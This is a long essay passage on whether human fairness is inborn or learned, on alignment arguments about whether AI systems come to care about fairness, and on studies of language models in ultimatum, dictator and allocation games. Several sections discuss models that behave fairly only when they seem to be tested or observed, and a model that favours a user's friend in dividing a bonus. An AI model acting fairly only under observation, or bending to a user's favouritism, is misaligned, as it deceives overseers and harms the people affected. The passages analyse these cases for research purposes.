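Nativists can answer the objection that infants already have rich experience by testing babies who have had almost none. Hamlin and Alessandra Geraci led a study in which five-day-olds preferred scenes of helping to scenes of hindering, according to UBC's *Kindness counts*. If outside laboratories confirm the result, it will be hard to argue that all social preferences come from experience. But the scenes did not show anyone dividing resources, and the much larger ManyBabies 4 study found no preference for helpers in infants several months older.

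Those who think fairness is learned can reply that nativists protect their theory from contrary evidence by making it vaguer. The results from the Samburu infants might refute an inborn rule of equal shares, but an inborn rule of treating like cases alike is compatible with those results, the Swedish ones and almost any others. Nativists could meet this objection by naming a way of dividing things that no group of children could easily come to see as fair.

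### What no theory explains well

No theory explains why children refused the larger share in Uganda and China but accepted it in Dakar. Ugandan children also distinguished least between selfish and equal divisions when punishing, which would be odd if Ugandan society taught equality unusually well.

Young children endorse equal sharing years before they practise it. Nativists can explain why children know the rule, and constructivists expect behaviour to change with age, but neither theory predicts such a long delay.

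Partner choice is especially hard to reconcile with the finding that children threw away a leftover eraser to keep things equal. Throwing it away gave no partner any benefit, though the children may have wanted to avoid looking greedy or biased.

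## Does it matter for AI whether human fairness is inborn or learned?

A language model has no ancestors who hunted together and no childhood among other children, but it learns about fairness from people who had both. Several writers on AI have therefore used theories about the origin of human values to draw conclusions about the values of AI systems. Most of them discuss kindness or values in general, so applying their arguments to fairness requires a further inference.

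### Knowing what is fair and acting on it

A system represents fairness if it can tell fair divisions from unfair ones by the standards of the people it learned from. It is moved by fairness if that difference changes what it does, even when an unfair choice would serve its other goals better. A con artist represents fairness well, because he must know which offers will look fair to his victims. The youngest children in the Boston sticker study also represented fairness, since they said they should give more stickers than they actually gave.

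Asking a model whether a division is fair tests only what it represents. Testing whether fairness influences its behaviour requires a situation in which something else favours an unfair choice. Such an influence would not imply that the model feels anything.

### The argument from human drives

The most pessimistic argument runs as follows:

1. People care about fairness because of drives that evolved in a particular kind of brain and a particular social setting.
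2. A language model has a different design and history, so it lacks those drives.
3. A system without the drives can learn how people talk about fairness without being moved by it.
4. So a model trained on human output will probably describe fairness without caring about it.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a detailed case of this kind about kindness and compassion in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). He is answering people who expect any young mind to become kind if it grows up among others and is rewarded for playing nicely. They point out that sociopaths have not taken over the human population, apparently because others can spot people who don't really care about them. Soares replies that kindness was only one way to win allies, and a reputation for honesty would also have worked. The same reply applies to the theory that fairness evolved because greedy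 people lose partners, since a trader who opens her books to everyone can keep her partners without caring about fair shares.

Soares adds that many details of human kindness could have turned out differently, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating people notice. Fairness has such details too, including how large a gap counts as unfair and how long a period people consider when they compare what each person got.

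Empathy may depend on an accident of brain design. In *Human Values Are Contingent* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares guess at why people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe. They suggest that our ancestors predicted each other by using their own brains as a template, and that the pain they imagined leaked into their own feelings. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its output, doesn't start with a humanlike brain that it could reuse in this way.

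Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needed no special evolutionary cause because it follows from the way brains learn to predict rewards. *Against empathy-by-default* replies that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta, so seeing someone else's pain need not feel like being in pain oneself. If Millidge is right, other systems that learn from rewards might develop empathy too, and the first premise is much weaker.

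The argument can survive with a small change even if people learn to be fair. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, proposes an inborn drive called Approval Reward in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). In his account, a person's brain produces a reward when someone they are dealing with seems pleased with them, or when they imagine a friend's approval. As a result, people pick up the norms around them and take pride in following them even when nobody is watching. If Byrnes is right, a child could learn every rule of fairness from adults and still need an inborn drive to care about them.

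This resembles the gene–culture theory, in which people learn the rules but have an inborn motive to follow them. Yudkowsky and Soares also give culture a large role, and credit Christian universalism with helping to end slavery. But they reject the idea that developers could raise an AI like a child, because the same upbringing would affect a different kind of mind differently. The argument therefore depends on something inborn that makes people care about fairness, but not on an inborn rule of fairness.

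The last step of this argument is the weakest. Even if a model lacks the human drives, training it to imitate people may give it some of the dispositions those drives produce. Byrnes thinks this has happened to some extent, since language models behave in ways typical of Approval Reward. He takes no position on whether this will last as they become more powerful. He is much more confident about agents that learn mainly from rewards. He expects them to have nothing like Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately include it.

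In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to expect models to do more than imitate people. Pretraining gives a model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on, and he argues that this makes its motives more likely to be built around them, though he accepts that a system can know a concept without being motivated by it. Natural selection could not build human motives around the concept of genetic fitness, because early humans had no such concept. Carlsmith still finds it quite plausible that the motives of current models would look strange if we fully understood them.

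Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that concepts turn into motives so easily. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they suggest that picking up preferences from one's surroundings is a human quirk, perhaps due to peer pressure. A model that picked up preferences indiscriminately would care about Hell about as much as Heaven. Human text also describes nepotism and embezzlement, so training on descriptions of fair shares gives a model no particular reason to prefer them. This is a good objection to relying on pretraining alone, but post-training rewards some kinds of behaviour over others, and Carlsmith notes that fairly basic techniques have produced good behaviour that often carries over to new situations.

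A fair disposition might also disappear later. Soares imagines an AI that is nice only when it can see a smiling person. If it notices this inconsistency, it might extend its niceness to people it can't see or stop being nice altogether. His critics reply that a system that already values other people's welfare would avoid changing itself in ways it expects to destroy that value. Their reply works only if the system holds the value firmly before it starts revising its own aims.

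### The argument from crude signals

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, start from the limits of what genes can do and reach a more hopeful conclusion:

1. Genes can wire a reward only to things with a predictable place in the brain, such as signals from the eye.
2. People learn complex ideas such as "cheating", and these ideas end up in different neurons in different people.
3. So genes cannot wire a reward directly to such ideas.
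4. People nevertheless come to care about them, so they must learn to do so with the help of cruder signals.
5. So another kind of learner might come to care about them too.

In 2022, Turner compared the limits of the genome to those of an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the engineer can't know where in the network the idea of a tree will form, so she can't attach anything to it. Turner listed things that genes could not detect for the same reason, including the thought that someone is scamming you. If genes could detect that thought, they might make it trigger a wish to punish the scammer. A responder in the ultimatum game feels something similar about a stingy offer.

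Turner doubts that genes could tie concern for others to the idea of a person by targeting the place in the brain where that idea usually forms. The brains of people born blind are organised quite differently, so the connection would miss its target and they would lose whatever concern for others depended on it. By August 2022, he gave only about a 3% chance that genes can directly reach several ideas of this kind.

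Pope and Turner developed this idea into shard theory, which holds that human values are collections of learned tendencies that particular situations activate. Suppose a toddler gives half a biscuit to her crying brother. He stops crying and their father smiles. An inborn circuit could plausibly detect and reward both events, and it would need no information about fairness to do so. The reward strengthens whatever thoughts led her to share. At first, the tendency may apply only to her brother and biscuits, but with more experience it spreads to other people and other things.

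One reply is that genes might specify a concept by supplying examples of it. A newly hatched gosling follows a nearby moving object, usually its mother, and this simple tendency gives it the examples from which it learns to recognise her. Similarly, an inborn circuit might make a child angry when someone else has food and the child has none, and the child could later extend that reaction to wages or an inheritance. Genes would then not need to wire in the concept directly, and whether the resulting sense of fairness is inborn or learned would have no simple answer.

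This reply has mixed implications for AI. A model has no inborn circuit that picks out examples of unfairness, but its developers can choose examples for it. However, examples that fit the intended concept usually fit other concepts too, a problem similar to the one Turner's engineer faces.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller also objects that shard theory is too close to the view that people are born as blank slates. He cites a review of twin studies covering 17,804 traits that found an average heritability of 0.49, and he lists sensitivity to injustice among the partly heritable values. He argues that if genes could not specify complex ideas because they cannot "scan" a finished brain, they could not build a heart or a spine either.

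Genes can build a heart without connecting it to an idea that the person won't acquire until years after birth, so the comparison with hearts doesn't answer Turner's point. The twin evidence doesn't refute shard theory either. If one girl's genes make her find a frown more unpleasant than her cousin does, she may learn to share sooner, and the difference between the girls will be partly genetic even though both had to learn. Pope made a similar reply. He said that shard theory is about how genes influence values, and his rough guess was that genes explain about half the variation in a given trait. Miller's evidence does count against the view that genes hardly affect values.

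Humans are evidence that a learner can come to care about fairness without anyone giving it a rule about fairness, but not that most learners would. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning system, which starts out somewhat like an untrained neural network, and a mostly hardwired steering system, which supplies goals and rewards. Two identical learning systems could acquire very different values if their steering systems differed. Byrnes has guessed that describing the brain's reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes, but omitting that circuitry could change everything the learner comes to value.

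Copying the human steering system would not be a safe solution. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes points out that human drives normally operate in a human body and culture, and that they also produce status-seeking and bloodlust. He also worries that people follow norms partly because they might get caught breaking them, while a vastly more capable AI might see no chance of getting caught. But he notes that people can also be motivated by how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, even though neither would report them.

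Many people give something in the dictator game, where the other player is powerless, but power over one stranger in a laboratory is a much milder test than the power Byrnes has in mind.

### The argument from the written record

Some of this debate may be unnecessary if a model simply learns from what people have written:

1. Text records what people judge to be fair and how they defend it, whatever caused those judgments.
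2. A model learns from the text, not from the cause.
3. So what a model learns about fairness depends on what the text covers, and not on whether fairness is inborn.

Imagine two worlds in which people have written exactly the same text and given exactly the same feedback to AI developers. In one world fairness is inborn, and in the other people learn it. Apart from random variation in training, the same procedure would produce the same model in both. In the notation of probability:

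P(model | data, training method, origin) = P(model | data, training method)

If we knew everything in an AI's training data and how it was trained, knowing whether human fairness is inborn or learned would add nothing. But nobody knows everything the data contain, so the origin of fairness may still be a clue to what is missing.

People rarely mention what everyone takes for granted. Byrnes compares people's relation to Approval Reward to a fish's relation to water, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans "invisibly share an enormous reef of values". A manager who asks for a bonus to be divided fairly doesn't add that the money should go to people, or that burning it would be a bad way to make the shares equal. Yet some children do throw away erasers to keep shares equal.

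Suppose a model has read 1,000 accounts of bonuses, each shared equally among workers who were in the office that day. The rule could be "equal shares for everyone who did the work" or "equal shares for everyone who did the work and is present". Both rules fit all 1,000 cases, so another thousand like them wouldn't help the model choose. If a worker who did the work is on sick leave when a bonus is shared, the model's answer depends on which rule its design and the rest of its training favour. Most people would include her without having to think about it.

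People leave an assumption out of their writing when they share it and rarely see anyone violate it, which can happen whether the assumption is inborn or learned. Hunger and pain are inborn, yet novels often describe both. People also complain about unfair shares, so text should cover common kinds of unfairness well. A learned custom can go unstated if everyone nearby knows it. If Samburu adults balance their gifts over many years, as Meristo and Zeidler suggest, they may never need to write the rule down.

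The reef comparison doesn't show how much text leaves out. To measure that, researchers could ask people to judge strange divisions, identify the assumptions behind their answers and search a model's training data for statements of those assumptions. If models made more mistakes about the assumptions that people rarely state, this would confirm that the gaps matter. Researchers would also need to check whether models can work out unstated assumptions from stories in which characters react to being treated badly.

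### The argument from a model's success

This argument runs in the opposite direction, from AI to human nature:

1. Nativists say that children could not learn fairness from experience without inborn help.
2. A language model begins without any inborn sense of fairness.
3. A model can learn from text to judge what people consider fair.
4. So children don't need inborn help either.

Even if models judge fairness perfectly, that doesn't refute the nativist claim that a child's experience contains too little information to learn fairness from, because models learn from far more text than children hear. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 36.5 million by her fifth birthday. A large model might be trained on the order of 10 trillion words, about 270,000 times as many.

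Comparing word counts exaggerates how much less data children get than language models, since children also see faces, handle food and get told off. Some parts of fairness also take little data to learn. A learner who is already considering the equality rule can identify it from a few examples of snacks being divided. But in that case, the evidence against nativism is the calculation that a few examples are enough, and the model's success adds very little to it.

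Even if a model learns fairness from no more words than a child hears, this doesn't show that people could learn it without an inborn sense of fairness, because the model's text comes from people who may have one. A person born blind can learn from conversation that scarlet is more like orange than like blue, but that information originally came from people who could see. A model's success shows that human text contains information about fairness, but not how people came to have that information.

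A better test would train learning agents without human text, give them goods to divide and let them choose their partners. If they developed something like the equality or merit rule, that would show the rule can arise without inborn knowledge of it. It would not show that humans lack such knowledge, just as a calculator's ability to add does not show how children learn to add. If the agents failed to develop either rule, that would be equally weak evidence for nativism, since the failure might be due to their design.

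The argument also leaves out motives. A nativist who thinks people are born disliking getting a smaller share than others can accept that a machine could learn to predict their complaints.

### Dividing one bonus

Suppose a manager asks a model to divide a $1,000 bonus between Dana and Eli, who have done equal work equally well. Neither has a special need, so equality and merit both require giving each $500. But the manager mentions that Dana is an old friend and he would love to see her get $800. Training has rewarded the model for pleasing users, which makes it more likely to follow his suggestion.

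| Fairness in people | Model only represents fairness | Model also acts on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Inborn | Gives Dana 800 and Eli 200, though it can identify 500 each as fair | Gives each 500 |
| Learned | Gives Dana 800 and Eli 200, though it can identify 500 each as fair | Gives each 500 |

The outcome for Eli differs by 300 dollars depending on whether the model acts on fairness. In this case, it doesn't matter to him whether human fairness is inborn, because human text covers favouritism at work thoroughly.

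The table shows why we can't infer whether a model will act fairly just from whether human fairness is inborn or learned. Even if fairness is inborn in people, training might produce the same behaviour in a model by another route. And even if people learn fairness, a model might not learn to act on it, because people may need inborn drives to care about what they learn. Either discovery could reasonably change our estimate of how likely a model is to act fairly, but only together with a theory of which drives matter and whether training can replace them.

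The origin of fairness may matter more when the model has learned the wrong idea of fairness. If it has learned that only workers who are present get a share, it will leave Eli out while he is on sick leave, even if it acts on fairness as it learned it. If people share an inborn assumption that absent workers count, they may never have spelled it out in the text the model learned from. If the assumption is a local custom, that text may contain other communities' customs instead. Knowing the origin would help a tester decide which unusual cases to try, but she still would not know how the model will handle them.

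Testing the model directly is usually much more informative. Suppose a model that acts on fairness resists the manager's hint 95% of the time, while one that only represents fairness resists it 30% of the time. If a model resists in five separate tests, the results favour the first possibility by (0.95/0.30)^5, or about 318 to 1. Someone whom Soares had persuaded that the odds were 10 to 1 against the model acting on fairness should now put them at about 32 to 1 in favour.

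That calculation assumes the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Byrnes expects that if someone secretly rewarded a robot for following rules, it would learn to want to be *noticed* following them. A model like that would pass all five tests and might still give Dana 800 dollars when it detected no sign of a check. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice. The tests should therefore include cases that look like ordinary work to the model.

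Eli could also get his 500 dollars from a model that doesn't care about fairness the way humans do. It might strictly follow a company policy of equal bonuses for equal work. Carlsmith argues that AI systems can be safe without human-like motives if they reliably reject dangerous options. He compares them to image classifiers, which sometimes make mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use. But he acknowledges that people find it harder to predict how a system with unfamiliar motives will act in a new situation. The manager might have no idea what the model would do if Eli had also spent a month training Dana and the policy didn't specify whether that counts as work.

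## How fairly do language models behave in tests built for people?

Researchers have tested language models on many of the games that economists use to study fairness in people. They describe a game in a prompt, ask the model for a decision, and repeat the prompt many times because the model's answer can vary.

### Offers from 8% to 68%

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game with $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 to split. In one version, the model played against a person. In others, the responder was another AI, or the model advised a human proposer. They used separate prompts to ask for the lowest share a responder should accept.

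| Model | Average offer | Average lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

People offer slightly more than 40% on average. Araujo and Uhlig describe three modes of behavior in models. In "Spock mode", a model offers as little as possible and accepts almost anything, as GPT-5 mini usually did. In "human mode", it offers close to half and turns down low offers. In "altruistic mode", it offers much more than half.

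The same model's offers can vary widely with the situation. Llama 3.3 offered a human-like 44% on average, but it offered about 92% of a 10-dollar pie when playing for itself against another AI, and about 20% when advising a person. In four of the six models, the share offered fell as the pie grew. Llama 3.2's share fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase.

The reason given for the altruistic offers was mostly the risk of rejection. In one explanation, Mistral advised a person to keep 1 dollar and give 9 to an AI, so that the person would be more likely to get something. In their revised paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the altruistic offers actually reflect this risk.

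This is terrible advice for making money. Keeping 1 dollar for certain is better than proposing an equal split only if the responder would accept the equal split less than a fifth of the time. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that people and models alike almost always accept offers of half or more. Either the models greatly overestimated the risk of rejection, or the explanation did not describe what produced the offer. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a stated reason does not reliably show how a model arrived at its number.

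*Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) extended the experiment to five consumer products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. Across 6,832 offers, the models' average offers ranged from 30 to 47%, with none of the extremes that Araujo and Uhlig had found. Gu suggests that training has pushed models towards human norms. That is plausible, but the two studies tested different models, and several of Araujo and Uhlig's were small enough to run on a laptop. To show that training caused the difference, researchers would have to test the same model before and after training.

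All five models offered 4 to 25 percentage points more when the responder was human. They also demanded 11 to 26 points more when deciding for a human responder. Gu thinks models have come to behave as if they were human. A simpler explanation is that they learned from their training text that people reject low offers, and predict that a machine is less likely to.

### What happens when nobody can refuse?

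If a model makes generous offers in the ultimatum game only to avoid rejection, it should give less in the dictator game, where the other player cannot reject the offer. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compares the two games in ten models, with 150 queries for each combination of game, stake and starting wealth. Its ultimatum instructions come from a 2011 experiment in Indian villages, where stakes ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and it adds a stake of 200,000.

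Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player could refuse: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more when the other player could not refuse. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these five failed to distinguish between the games.

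A model might also give a powerless person more out of something like consideration, or the wording may have mattered. The original instructions included language meant to draw out low offers in the ultimatum game. If the dictator version lacked some of it, models could have given more there for that reason alone. Whatever the explanation, avoiding rejection can't be the main reason for these five models' generosity. Araujo and Uhlig's most generous models were not among the ten, so they still need to be tested this way.

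DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing as dictator. As proposer, it most often offered a single rupee, and in its written reasoning it considered how little it could offer without being refused. These low offers may reflect how it interpreted the task. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models that reason before answering tend to maximise expected gains when the prompt gives them no other goal. A model that assumes the aim of a game is to earn the most will look selfish, even if it would divide a real bonus equally.

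Four of the ten models were more generous than the Indian villagers at every stake, two were less generous, and for the other four it depended on the stake. Most models offered less when told that they already had 493 rupees, though prior earnings had made no significant difference to the villagers' offers. Polachek and colleagues then added a sentence telling the models to respond as a human would, which raised offers in seven of them. Some of those seven were already more generous than the villagers, so the instruction made them behave less like the people in the experiment.

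### Gemma's envy and guilt

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) estimates the two numbers in Fehr and Schmidt's formula for Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google. The model played the ultimatum game 100 times in each setting, with pies of 2 to 10 units. Its estimated α (dislike of having less) was 0.454, and its estimated β (dislike of having more) was 0.542.

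According to the formula, a responder with that α should reject any share below 0.454 / (1 + 2 × 0.454), or about 24%. A dictator with that β should split the money equally, because β is above 0.5. The table compares this with the human averages from Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis.

| | α | β | Rejects shares below | As dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.454 | 0.542 | 24% | Splits equally |
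| Average person | 0.467 | 0.331 | 24% | Keeps everything |
| Average person, corrected for publication bias | 0.340 | 0.400 | 20% | Keeps everything |

Gemma's α is very close to the human meta-analytic average. Corazzini and colleagues, who compare it with a range of 0.6 to 1.0, call it substantially lower than the human value. Gemma's β is larger than its α, and the human averages show the same order after correction for publication bias, although Corazzini and colleagues say that Gemma reverses the human pattern.

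The estimate of α also conflicts with Corazzini and colleagues' report that Gemma accepted practically any positive offer. A responder who accepts 1 unit out of 10 ends up 8 behind, so accepting has a utility of 1 − 8α. That is positive only if α is below 0.125, so a model with an α of 0.454 should have refused that offer.

The β estimate comes from Gemma's average offer in the ultimatum game, so it may reflect caution about rejection as well as dislike of having more than the other player.

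### Punishing a gap of two points

Fairness can also show in how a model reacts when one stranger treats another unfairly. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 agents made by giving four models different personas. A dictator divided 30 points with a receiver. An observer with 10 points could then give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the dictator's earnings to nothing.

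People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models behaved as if applying a rule. Their punishment rate jumped between an equal split (15:15) and 16:14, then stayed high up to 20:10. The models also gave less weight to cost than people did. In an analysis of what predicted each decision, cost had 31% of the weight for people and between 11% and 28% for the models. GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost rose.

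A dislike of unequal outcomes can't explain why a model would punish a 16:14 split, because the punishment takes all 16 points from the dictator and leaves the receiver with 14, which widens the gap from 2 points to 14. The models' behaviour makes more sense as enforcement of a rule that shares should be equal. By contrast, when children in McAuliffe and colleagues' experiment cancelled a selfish division, both of the other children got nothing, so the outcome was equal.

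Liu and colleagues also asked participants to rate how pleasant and how intense their emotions were. Models that reported more negative emotion after an unfair split generally punished more, and asking for the ratings increased punishment in both people and models. Liu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that emotion guides the models' decisions. But asking about feelings also draws attention to the unfairness, which could affect a model's next answer without any emotion.

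Polachek's experiment also tested DeepSeek-R1. As a dictator, the model kept almost everything, but as an observer, its odds of punishing were about 45 times those of the human participants. The prompts differed, and only Liu's agents had personas, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the results suggest that a model can strictly enforce equality on others without practising it, and that no single game can measure how fair a model is.

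### Equal shares, no envy or the best deal for the worst-off

The games above involve money or points, which are worth the same to everyone. Dividing objects is harder because people value them differently. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) tested three standards for such cases. An allocation is equitable if it minimizes the gap between the best-off and worst-off person, judged by how much each values their own share. It is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. It is maximin if it gives the worst-off person as much as possible.

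These standards can conflict. Suppose Maya values a bicycle at 45, a guitar at 20 and a tent at 35, while Noah values them at 35, 40 and 25. The numbers come from one of Hosseini and Khanna's examples.

| Maya gets | Noah gets | Value to Maya | Value to Noah | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | Bicycle | 35 | 35 | Equal, but nobody gets the guitar and Maya envies Noah |
| Bicycle | Guitar | 45 | 40 | No envy, but nobody gets the tent |
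| Bicycle | Guitar, tent | 45 | 65 | Best for the worst-off |
| Bicycle, tent | Guitar | 80 | 40 | Highest total value |

Hosseini and Khanna gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten problems from a 2007 study of people, and asked each model 100 times for the fairest allocation. People chose perfectly equal allocations much more often than the models did. The models more often chose allocations that were envy-free, meaning nobody would prefer someone else's share, or efficient, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing. They usually chose a maximin allocation, which gives the worst-off person as much as possible, only if it was also envy-free. In a problem where the equal allocation met none of these other standards, 33% of people still chose it, while GPT-4o chose it once in 100 answers and the other models never did.

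In another problem, giving three people one object each left them with values of 45, 40 and 45, and there were 5 units of money to hand out. Giving the money to the person with 40 makes everyone equal. Fifty-five percent of the human participants proposed this, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's and none of the other two models'.

Hosseini and Khanna tested whether the models gave less weight to equality or failed to find the equal allocation by offering them a menu of allocations. With the menu, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal allocation more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude chose it more than 70% of the time in four of them. For these two models, much of the difficulty was in finding the allocation. Their explanations often described giving objects one at a time to whoever valued them most, and contained mistakes in comparing values. Newer models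 calculate much better than these 2024 models, so they may also do better on the original task.

Gemini and Llama chose the equal allocation less than 2% of the time even when choosing from the menu, so better arithmetic would not have been enough to fix their answers. The models' answers also changed when the prompt made them one of the recipients, sometimes in their own favour and sometimes against it, while people's answers did not change significantly.

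### Have the models already read the answers?

The ultimatum game appears in many papers and textbooks, so a model may have learned its rules, the usual human offer and the theoretical solution during training. The model will look fair if it repeats the usual human offer and selfish if it repeats the theoretical solution, but neither answer necessarily shows how it would divide something in an unfamiliar situation.

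Araujo and Uhlig call this possibility "Parrot Mode" and, based on the models' explanations, think it played little or no role. But some of those explanations mention Nash equilibrium or tit-for-tat, which are terms from the game theory literature. A model can also reproduce a familiar answer without saying where it comes from, so its explanations are a weak test of whether it is doing so.

A better test would disguise the game. Suppose a company owes a landlord and a tenant a joint refund of $1,000 but will pay only if both sign an agreement on how to divide it. If the landlord asks a model to draft the agreement, the model is playing the ultimatum game without being told. If only the landlord has to sign, it is playing the dictator game.

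Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) ran the closest published test, in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. They wrote 40 versions of each of seven games, changing the story but not the payoffs. For each model, they used some versions to fit a simple formula that predicted its choices from the payoffs. They then checked how well the formula described the model's choices in a version they had left out, compared with a formula fitted to that version. On their scale, 0 means the two formulas do equally well, and 1 is the largest possible difference.

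| Game | Average difference between versions |
|---|---|
| Choosing between lotteries | 0.05 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.48 |
| Dictator game | 0.53 |

A model's behaviour in one version of a fairness game is a poor guide to its behaviour in another, even when the payoffs are the same. Asking the models to reason step by step made them more consistent on average, but less consistent in the ultimatum game. The four models in the main comparison were small or old. Dong and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoner, and it was fairly consistent, but only in three games that are not about sharing.

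People are sensitive to descriptions too. The Au and Gnau of New Guinea seem to have treated generous offers as gifts that would leave them obligated to the giver. To find out whether models are less consistent than people, researchers would need to test people on the same 40 versions.

Other details of the prompt also matter. In the trust game, one player sends money, which is multiplied before it reaches the other player, who decides how much to return. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that the persona assigned to a model affected its answers in such games more than the choice of model did. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied twelve models choosing between investments. Changing the order of the options, or adding one that was clearly worse, altered how strongly a model preferred one option to another.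 The ranking usually stayed the same, but the choice could change when two options were nearly tied. Their study was about risk, but a fairness experiment that always lists the equal split first could have the same problem.

Models also don't get to spend the money. In Hufe and Weishaar's study, people showed nearly identical fairness preferences with hypothetical and real stakes, but people know what giving up 9 dollars would mean for them. When a model in Liu's experiment gives up 9 of its 10 points to punish a dictator, it loses nothing it could have used, which may explain its low sensitivity to cost. A more realistic test would give a model a goal, such as finishing a project within a budget, and make treating a contractor unfairly the easiest way to reach it.

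Collecting many answers from a model can make results look more precise than they are. Asking one model the same question 150 times is more like interviewing one person 150 times than interviewing 150 people, and using different personas doesn't entirely solve this. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* notes that models' answers vary far less than people's. It also describes an experiment in which models became more generous when the prompt said that a third party would observe their choices, so a model's behavior in a test may not show how it behaves unobserved.

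These experiments also don't show how the newest models behave. The newest models named in Polachek's study are GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that differences between how people and models play have persisted across model generations, so greater capability alone may not remove them. But the extreme offers that Araujo and Uhlig found in small models aren't necessarily typical of current models.

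### Should a model behave like a person?

Most of these studies compare models with people, but people often don't do what they think is right. Many people in the dictator game keep most of the money, though people generally consider an equal split the most appropriate. A model that copied their behavior perfectly would fall short in the same way.

People may also expect different behavior from a model than from a person. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,658 people judged decisions made by people or by models acting for them. In the first, 1,153 British participants rated all eleven ways to divide £10 in whole pounds in the dictator game. They could earn a bonus by giving the same rating as most other participants, which encouraged them to report the shared norm instead of a personal opinion.

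The equal split got the highest rating whether a person or a model made it. But eight of the eleven splits, including the equal one, got lower ratings when a model made them. On a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), the drop was 0.10 for giving nothing, 0.17 for giving £2, 0.21 for giving £4, 0.20 for the equal split and 0.12 for giving £6. There was no significant drop for giving £8 or more.

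On average, then, people were harsher on a model's selfish splits than on its generous ones. But having a model rather than a person make the split lowered ratings about as much for an equal split as for giving £4, and less for giving nothing. If the participants had objected only to selfishness, they should have rated a model's equal split as highly as a person's. Some may have disliked handing such a decision to a machine at all. The drop may look small for the most selfish splits because people already rated those very low when a person made them.

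In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged rejections in the ultimatum game. They considered it about as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so. They were more accepting of a person rejecting an offer if it came from a model, but the difference was clear only for offers of 6 or more out of 10. They judged rejections of low offers much the same whether the offer came from a model or a person.

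What people judge appropriate may differ from how they play. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024) found in *Ultimatum bargaining* that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike in the ultimatum game, but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human.

Judging a generous model also depends on who benefits. When Mistral advises a person to give away 9 dollars out of 10, the person bears the loss and might reasonably call this bad advice. A model that divides money between two employees has no duty to favour either one, so an equal split for equal work is a sensible standard. In a negotiation, a model should look after its user's interests without cheating the other side, but we can't tell from the average human offer how far it should favour its user.

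## Whose fairness do models learn, and how firmly does training fix it?

No model can share everyone's idea of fairness, because people disagree. Norwegian and Chinese adults, for instance, differ widely over inequality that comes from luck, so any single answer will suit one group better than the other. The text the model learned from and the training its developers added afterwards both affect which group it suits.

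### Whose answers do models give?

*Which Humans?*, a 2023 paper by Mohammad Atari, Joseph Henrich and colleagues, compared a GPT model's answers to psychological questions with those of people around the world. It found that the model's answers were closest to those of people in WEIRD societies. The greater a country's cultural distance from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70.

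Later work has found a similar skew. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation of five GPT models whose values closely resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models with responses to the World Values Survey, which has collected data on people's values in more than 90 countries since 1981. The models matched respondents' opinions well in only a few countries, and matched recent opinions better than older ones.

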